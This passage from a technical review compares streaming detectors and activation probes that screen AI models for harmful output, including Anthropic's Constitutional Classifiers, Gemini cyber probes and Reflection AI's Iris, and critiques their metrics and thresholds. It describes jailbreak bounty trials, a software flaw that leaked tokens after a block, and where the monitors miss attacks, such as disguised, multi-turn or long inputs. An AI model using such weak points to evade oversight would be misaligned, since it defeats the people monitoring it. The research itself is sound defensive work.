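A detector can also judge whole replies well but be worse at locating the harm within them. On SingStreamBench, a probe called Kelp had the highest AUROC for whole replies, at 0.994, but only 0.909 for tokens. The larger SingProbe detector scored 0.992 for whole replies and 0.960 for tokens. The same team built SingProbe and the benchmark and trained this version of Kelp, so another group should repeat the comparison. Even with a high token AUROC, an operator can't infer how many replies would trigger an alarm before the onset of harm at a usable threshold.

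In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had human annotators mark every token with explicitly harmful content in 300 replies whose harmful passages were easy to locate. The first marked token is the onset.

NExT-Guard is a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector typically uses the 32 features that best distinguish unsafe from safe examples, and it fires when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

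Fang and colleagues compared where in the replies each detector first fired with where the annotators had marked the onset. NExT-Guard's alarms were spread across the replies much as the onsets were. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor fired near the beginning more often. Fang and colleagues call these early alarms premature and attribute them to single alarming words.

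This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two sets of positions can have the same spread without matching on any reply. Suppose half the replies turn harmful after 10% of the text and the other half after 50%. A detector that fired at 50% in the first group and 10% in the second would match the spread, but its alarms would all be late in the first group and early in the second. The researchers could have avoided this problem by reporting how often each detector fired on a reply before that reply turned harmful.

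NExT-Guard has also done less well when tested by others. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports an average F1 of 0.63 for NExT-Guard on eight sets of replies, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. Alibaba was testing a competitor to its own detector, ran it on a different model, and had to choose the settings itself, so the gap may be exaggerated.

### Is an early alarm a mistake?

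For Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, an early alarm is the aim. Their detector, StreamGuard, forecasts how harmful a reply is likely to become. For a request *x* and the first *t* tokens of the reply, it estimates

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[harm of the finished reply | x, y₁…y_t]

where E[ ] is the average over the ways the reply might continue. To create training data, the researchers have four language models each continue a prefix four times. A guard model scores the 16 finished replies from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75.

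The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high target because most continuations would be harmful. A reply that has only reached "The" gets a low target, even if it later turns harmful. Labelling every prefix of a harmful reply as harmful would instead teach the detector to react to "The". Setting targets by likely continuations also means that nobody has to mark exactly where the harm begins in the training data.

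Kavumba and colleagues tested alarm timing on 813 unsafe replies, each labeled with the sentence where harm begins. They counted an alarm as on time if it came at or before the end of that sentence. They chose the end because the sentence often starts with neutral words.

| Detector (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

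StreamGuard caught more replies than Qwen3Guard, but its alarms were no more likely to be on time. Of the replies each detector caught, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard flagged 97.6%.

The test could hardly have shown an advantage for forecasting, because the labelled sentence comes first in 91% of the replies. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of every reply would be on time every time. StreamGuard does not do that, since it flagged only 4.5% of the safe replies in a separate test. But those safe replies were not written to open like the unsafe ones, so the result does not measure how often StreamGuard would stop a reply that starts suspiciously but stays safe.

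Alarm positions are even harder to interpret without onset labels. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the unsafe replies it caught triggered an alarm within the first tenth of the text. The detector could be quickly catching harm that starts early, or it could be reacting to the request.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* provides better evidence that forecasting is possible. It started with 500 safe openings, recorded its probe's score at the last token of each, and had the model continue each opening eight times. A separate guard model judged the results. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The probe therefore detected a risk that had not yet appeared in the reply. Some of that information may have come from the request, since the activations depend on it too.

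The same numbers are also a good reason not to stop replies early. Even in the highest group, 57% of continuations were safe, so an operator who cut off every reply at that point would have been wrong more often than right.

Early alarms make sense when acting on them causes little disruption, such as when the operator runs a second check or has the model try a different continuation. Another SingProbe experiment started with 16 safe openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe replies, and the model extended each one in 24 ways. Discarding the highest-scoring half of the extensions cut the share of unsafe replies from about 76% to 53%, without refusing any users. Early alarms also make sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible, such as an agent sending out confidential files, and the operator is willing to accept more interruptions.

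If an alarm ends a conversation or suspends an account, the operator should wait until harmful content appears. A reviewer needs to be able to identify the harmful content, and the user deserves an explanation.

Forecasts would be easier to judge if test sets included safe and harmful traces with the same openings, in realistic proportions. Each early alarm would then also count as a false positive on the safe traces that begin the same way. Testers could also check the forecasts directly, since about 40% of the openings that a detector rates at 40% risk should turn harmful. SingStreamBench's safe continuations and the refusal twins already provide shared openings, but the researchers decided how many of each to generate, so neither shows how often a trace with a suspicious opening stays safe in real traffic.

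## Four evaluations of detectors built for deployment

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have published tests of detectors they built to run alongside their own models. Anthropic's two detectors screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other two screen for help with cyberattacks. The companies used different data, thresholds and units of counting, so most of their headline figures measure different things.

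### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's detectors on data generated from a "constitution", which consists of written lists of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm wrote requests covering both lists, then harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translated and reworded these examples to produce more, and added benign requests from contractors. Anthropic can change what the detectors block by editing the constitution and generating new data.

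Of the two detectors, one for requests and one for replies, the second estimated at every token whether the finished reply would be harmful.

The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall on jailbreak attempts among those that met three limits on false positives. The detectors could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points to the rate on OR-Bench, and the rate on single-turn WildChat requests could not exceed 5%.

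The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts that relied on techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood more than 95% of them with the detectors and 14% without. These figures measure the whole system rather than the detectors' recall, because an attempt also failed if the model refused or gave too little harmful detail. The attempts are also far from independent, since they all sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons.

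To measure the effect on users, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The effect also depended on the policy. Detectors built the same way from a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

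The paper's best-known result comes from a different system, an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make a product useless. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model guarded by this prototype to answer ten harmful questions, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. The trial shows that such detectors can be hard to get past when a high false-positive rate is acceptable.

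It also exposed an error in the surrounding software that testing the detectors alone would have missed. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the detector had fired, which made one report seem completely successful.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ and two-stage detection

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate detectors with the conversation-level design described earlier, then worked on reducing its compute. Their first two-stage version used a small language model to screen all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second model that needed three times as much compute. If a check by the second model takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little.

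The final version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe as the first stage. Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that probes work well in that position. The probe costs almost nothing and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cost. For these exchanges, the system combines both scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

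Combining the probe and the language model works better than using the second stage alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two language models of different sizes made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

A two-stage system cannot catch an exchange that its first stage lets through. For example, if the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those, overall recall is about 93%. These rates are hypothetical, because the paper does not give recall for each stage.

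### Letting a harmless beginning score low

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every prefix. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. An ordinary training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared beginning towards 50%, because one of its two labels is "harmful".

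Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each position in the text by its own score:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and a positive score means "harmful". The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the highest scores. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at all positions.

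Suppose an exchange has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a loss of 2.7, nearly all of it from the two low scores at the beginning. The new weights give a loss of 0.06, so the probe can keep scoring the harmless beginning low. If the exchange is harmless and the 3 is a false alarm, the new weights raise the loss from 1.0 to 3.0. This larger penalty suits a live detector because one false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

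The researchers tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts they had not used in training. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful reply that the probe did not flag, slightly more than with a detector built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the researchers counted an attempt as caught if the detector flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful text had appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the language models did.

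In a paid trial of the complete system, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious way past it. The two-stage version without a probe had a higher rate, with five in 569,000 attempts. However, a system with that rate would produce one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, so the trial does not establish that the final version is harder to get past.

### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

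Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Nobody labelled those queries, so the figure is not a false positive rate. The refusal rate *r* combines correct and false alarms:

r = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is prevalence. When harm is rare, *r* is close to an upper limit on the FPR, since correct alarms can only take up part of it. The actual FPR, and how many of the refused queries were harmful, depend on a prevalence that nobody measured.

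Suppose the refusal rate is 0.05% and recall is 90%. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, the FPR is 0.041% and 18% of refusals are correct. If one in 2,000 is harmful, the FPR is 0.005% and 90% of refusals are correct. A company could narrow this range by having people label a random sample of the refused queries.

The paper exaggerates the improvement by comparing its 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%. The 0.38% was an *increase* in refusals over a model that already refused some requests, and it was measured with a chemistry-only policy on a different sample of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic.

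| System | Refusals on production traffic | Detector cost, relative to older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% |
| One conversation-level detector | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two language models in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version refused slightly more than the two before it, though it ran on different traffic. Its clear advantage is cost.

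### Gemini probes and longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash before the model replies. To see how the probes would handle real inputs longer than their training data, they trained most of them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A program made these long prompts by placing a short request, harmful or benign, before, after or among large amounts of code.

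Security experts wrote or chose the short attack prompts and the harmless security questions. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic. In the harmful ones, malicious intent emerged over several turns, and the benign ones developed similarly without becoming malicious.

The researchers chose thresholds by minimising the weighted error described earlier, but their validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary benign prompts. The weight for harmless security questions therefore affected the final scores but not the thresholds. The researchers also deliberately validated on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and tested on ordinary prompts entirely about coding.

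| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
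| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it also failed on these prompts. Taking the highest running average finds the request, but a long benign prompt then has many chances to score high by accident.

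The selected probe is a compromise between accuracy and training cost. It takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It handled long prompts well without being trained on any. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error (2.38% against 2.64%) but cost 22 times as much to train.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and the evidence on them is limited. The reported false positive rates on benign conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 of them. If so, the selected probe flagged seven, and the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 5% to 22%. On attack prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised, the probe missed 42.5% and prompted Flash missed 20.7%.

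One probe tested by Kramár and colleagues had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that it outperforms all the language models, but in their results table it beats only the smaller Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

Probes are more useful when paired with a language model, in this case Flash. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and asks Flash about those in between. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, a high score from the probe always leads to a second check. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

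The size of that gain is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers found the best thresholds by comparing errors on the test data. The test also leaves out Gemini's replies, so it cannot show whether the system would catch an attack that becomes clear only as the model answers.

### Iris Cyber Probe and its labels

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe monitors an AI agent's whole session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on the activations of Beam, the company's own language model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. At every token, it reads one layer of Beam and updates a small memory that carries information forward from earlier messages.

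About 53% of the corpus's 65,059 conversations come from deployment, a third from a synthetic campaign, and the rest from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. In the synthetic campaign, one AI agent tried to get another to carry out a harmful or harmless task, using either real software or tools whose outputs a language model made up. Related conversations stay in the same split. The median test conversation has about 19,000 tokens, and the longest has 221,000.

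The researchers divided the conversations into "chunks", each covering one request, action or explanation. The training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful. Because each chunk has its own label, harmless parts of a session with a criminal purpose, such as a refusal or unrelated work, can be labelled harmless.

A language model labelled the chunks in two steps. It first read the complete conversation and divided it into chunks. A judge model then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk got a label only if every reachable branch led to the same verdict.

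Only 99 of about 117,000 request and assistance chunks in the test data were left unlabelled. The test therefore excluded few hard cases, but the judge may have labelled chunks that it should have left unlabelled. No person labelled the test set.

Agents often reason about an action before taking it, and one chunk can contain both. An alarm during the reasoning then counts as correct. If only the tool call were labeled harmful, the same alarm would count as false, even though the earlier warning is more useful.

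### Setting thresholds on whole traces

The probe needs one threshold for user requests and another for the model's assistance, because benign chunks of the two kinds have different scores. Alfano and colleagues set them in two steps:

1. On validation data, choose a reference threshold for each kind of chunk that flags 5% of its benign chunks.
2. Raise or lower both thresholds by the same amount until they flag at most 5% of benign *traces*.

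With reference thresholds of 2 for requests and 3 for assistance, a shift of 0.5 gives final thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5. The researchers also made a stricter version with limits of 1% and used the same procedure for every detector in the main comparison.

They compared the probe with three language models that received the cyber policy and rated each chunk from 0 to 100. The table gives results at the 5% setting and also includes a simpler probe with no memory.

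| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful traces caught | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The paper's headline combines rates for different units, the 93.1% of chunks caught and the 5.44% of benign traces flagged. Per chunk, the false positive rate was 10.8%, about twice the rate per trace. Most of those false alarms came from harmful traces, where the probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled benign, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign traces. When the researchers read some of these flagged chunks from harmful traces, many seemed harmful, so some of the labels may be wrong. The researchers left the labels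 and results unchanged.

Iris's lead over Kimi K3 also depends on the unit: it is 20 percentage points for chunks but only 1.5 for traces, which is within the margin of error. A harmful trace contains about nine harmful chunks on average, and catching any one is enough to flag the trace. An operator that only wants to find malicious sessions would do nearly as well with Kimi K3 at this setting, apart from the cost.

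Iris is more clearly ahead at the 1% setting, where it caught 80.2% of harmful traces, compared with 64.9% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also flagged slightly more of the benign test traces, so a stricter threshold does not explain its lower recall.

The chunk results matter more to an operator that wants to intervene at the right moment. Part of the 20-point lead comes from Iris flagging more benign chunks. But Iris also did better when the researchers compared the detectors across the same range of false positive rates, up to 10%. It scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap in recall was widest for harmful assistance from the model itself, where Iris caught 92.4% of chunks and Kimi K3 caught 67.5%.

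Such misses can be close. In one trace, a user asks the agent to destroy a company's billing records and presents this as routine work. Kimi K3 missed both the request, which it rated 55 against a threshold of 63, and the agent's response, which it rated 50 against a threshold of 73. Iris flagged both the request and the response.

Even Iris often fired late. Its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of the 2,828 harmful traces, within that chunk in 56% and after it in 28%. It missed the other 6%. The 94.1% recall for traces therefore includes many sessions in which the agent could have done some harm before the alarm.

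### Chunk labels against trace labels

Alfano and colleagues tested whether chunk labels were worth the effort by training pairs of probes that were identical except that one learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label for the whole trace. The table shows one pair, scored on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful traces |
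|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

In the other two pairs, too, the probe trained on trace labels was slightly better at identifying harmful traces but poor at finding the harm within them. This makes sense because training on trace labels rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful trace and never teaches the probe to lower its score when the agent refuses. A developer who tested only on whole traces would have chosen the trace labels.

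The source of the training data also affected the scores. A probe trained only on the synthetic campaign scored 0.937 on new traces from that campaign but 0.698 on deployment and vendor traces. A probe trained on a similar number of chunks from all the sources scored 0.930 on the campaign traces and 0.836 on the deployment and vendor traces.

Even the full probe did worse on deployment traces. At the 1% setting, it caught 92.1% of harmful traces from the synthetic campaign and 72.7% of those from deployment.

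### Coding sessions, isolated requests and recorded attacks

The researchers then applied the same thresholds to three outside datasets. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from SWE-chat, Iris flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. The 0.56% rate is about a tenth of the rate on benign test traces, which contain much more material that resembles an attack.

The language models flagged even fewer coding sessions, between 0% and 0.09% at the 5% setting. But they usually read each session once, after it had ended, and had separate thresholds for this task. Iris checked every token of sessions up to a million tokens long, so it had far more chances to raise a false alarm.

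On isolated requests, all three language models did better than Iris at false positive rates below 10%, although Iris had the highest AUROC, at 0.962. The test used 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests published by Meta. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the benign ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. The harmful and benign requests come from different parts of CyberSecEval, so differences in style may have helped every detector.

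The third dataset consists of attacks on Beam by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed these successes, Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. The remaining 87 (0.56% of all attempts) were spread over 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test, so a persistent attacker could still have achieved some goals. Shade had also received no feedback from Iris, and an attacker that could adapt to the probe might do better.

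### Comparing a live probe with an offline judge

Alfano and colleagues warn that their comparison with language models is not a realistic test of live monitoring. The language models received complete chunks with marked boundaries. No live system would have these boundaries, because the model that marked them had access to the whole conversation. Iris scored tokens as they arrived, without these boundaries, although the researchers used them afterwards to count its alarms.

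Other features of the test favoured Iris. It was trained on more than 800,000 harmless and 230,000 harmful examples labelled by the same procedure as the test set, so it could learn that procedure's biases and mistakes. The language models were given only the written policy and classified each chunk in a single call, with little reasoning. As the researchers point out, a probe can beat these single calls without being better than the longer procedure that produced its labels. A sample labelled by security experts would help show how much of Iris's lead comes from matching the labelling procedure.

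Speed is part of the practical case for Iris. With 64 simultaneous users, running Iris on a separate processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. When Iris shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

OpenAI also described probes of this kind in November 2026, in a post called *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's design combines evidence from different tokens using learned attention weights and trains on one label per turn. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe with similar attention weighting on their own data. It caught 88.4% of harmful chunks but flagged 16.7% of benign ones, while Iris flagged 10.8% of benign chunks. They trained the probe on chunk labels and did not try to reproduce OpenAI's system, so these figures do not measure how well OpenAI's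 probes work.

### Which figures can be compared

| System | What it reads | Result on harmful data | Result on benign or unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | The request; separately, the reply so far | More than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts failed | 0.38 points more refusals in 5,000 unlabelled conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The request and the reply so far | One serious way past it in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of unlabelled queries refused |
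| Gemini, selected probe | The input, before any reply | 91.4% of short attacks caught, 97.0% of long and 73.8% of multi-turn | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts flagged, 1.2% of long |
| Iris Cyber Probe, 5% setting | The whole session so far | 93.1% of harmful chunks and 94.1% of harmful traces caught | 5.44% of benign test traces and 0.56% of coding sessions flagged |

The first system's 95% is not directly comparable to Iris's 93.1%, because the 95% is the share of attacks that failed for any reason and the 93.1% is a detector's recall.

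Iris's false-positive rate of 5.44% and Anthropic's 0.05% come from different kinds of data, so they don't show that Iris raises a hundred times as many false alarms. Iris's researchers chose a threshold that would flag about 5% of difficult benign traces, while Anthropic's figure comes from everyday queries. Iris's rate on coding sessions is a closer match, but it counts whole sessions rather than single queries.

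Recall cannot be calculated from the number of ways people find past a system in a paid trial, because that number depends on their skill, the reward and the rules for which bypasses count as serious. Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between its trials, so the counts from those trials are hard to compare.

Even the two cyberattack probes are hard to compare, though both read activations to detect the same kind of misuse. Their makers used different policies, and the Gemini probe classifies an input before the model replies, while Iris also classifies the agent's actions. Each probe works only on its own model's activations. Testers could still compare them by replaying the same recorded conversations through both models, as Alfano and colleagues did when they ran traces from other models through Beam.
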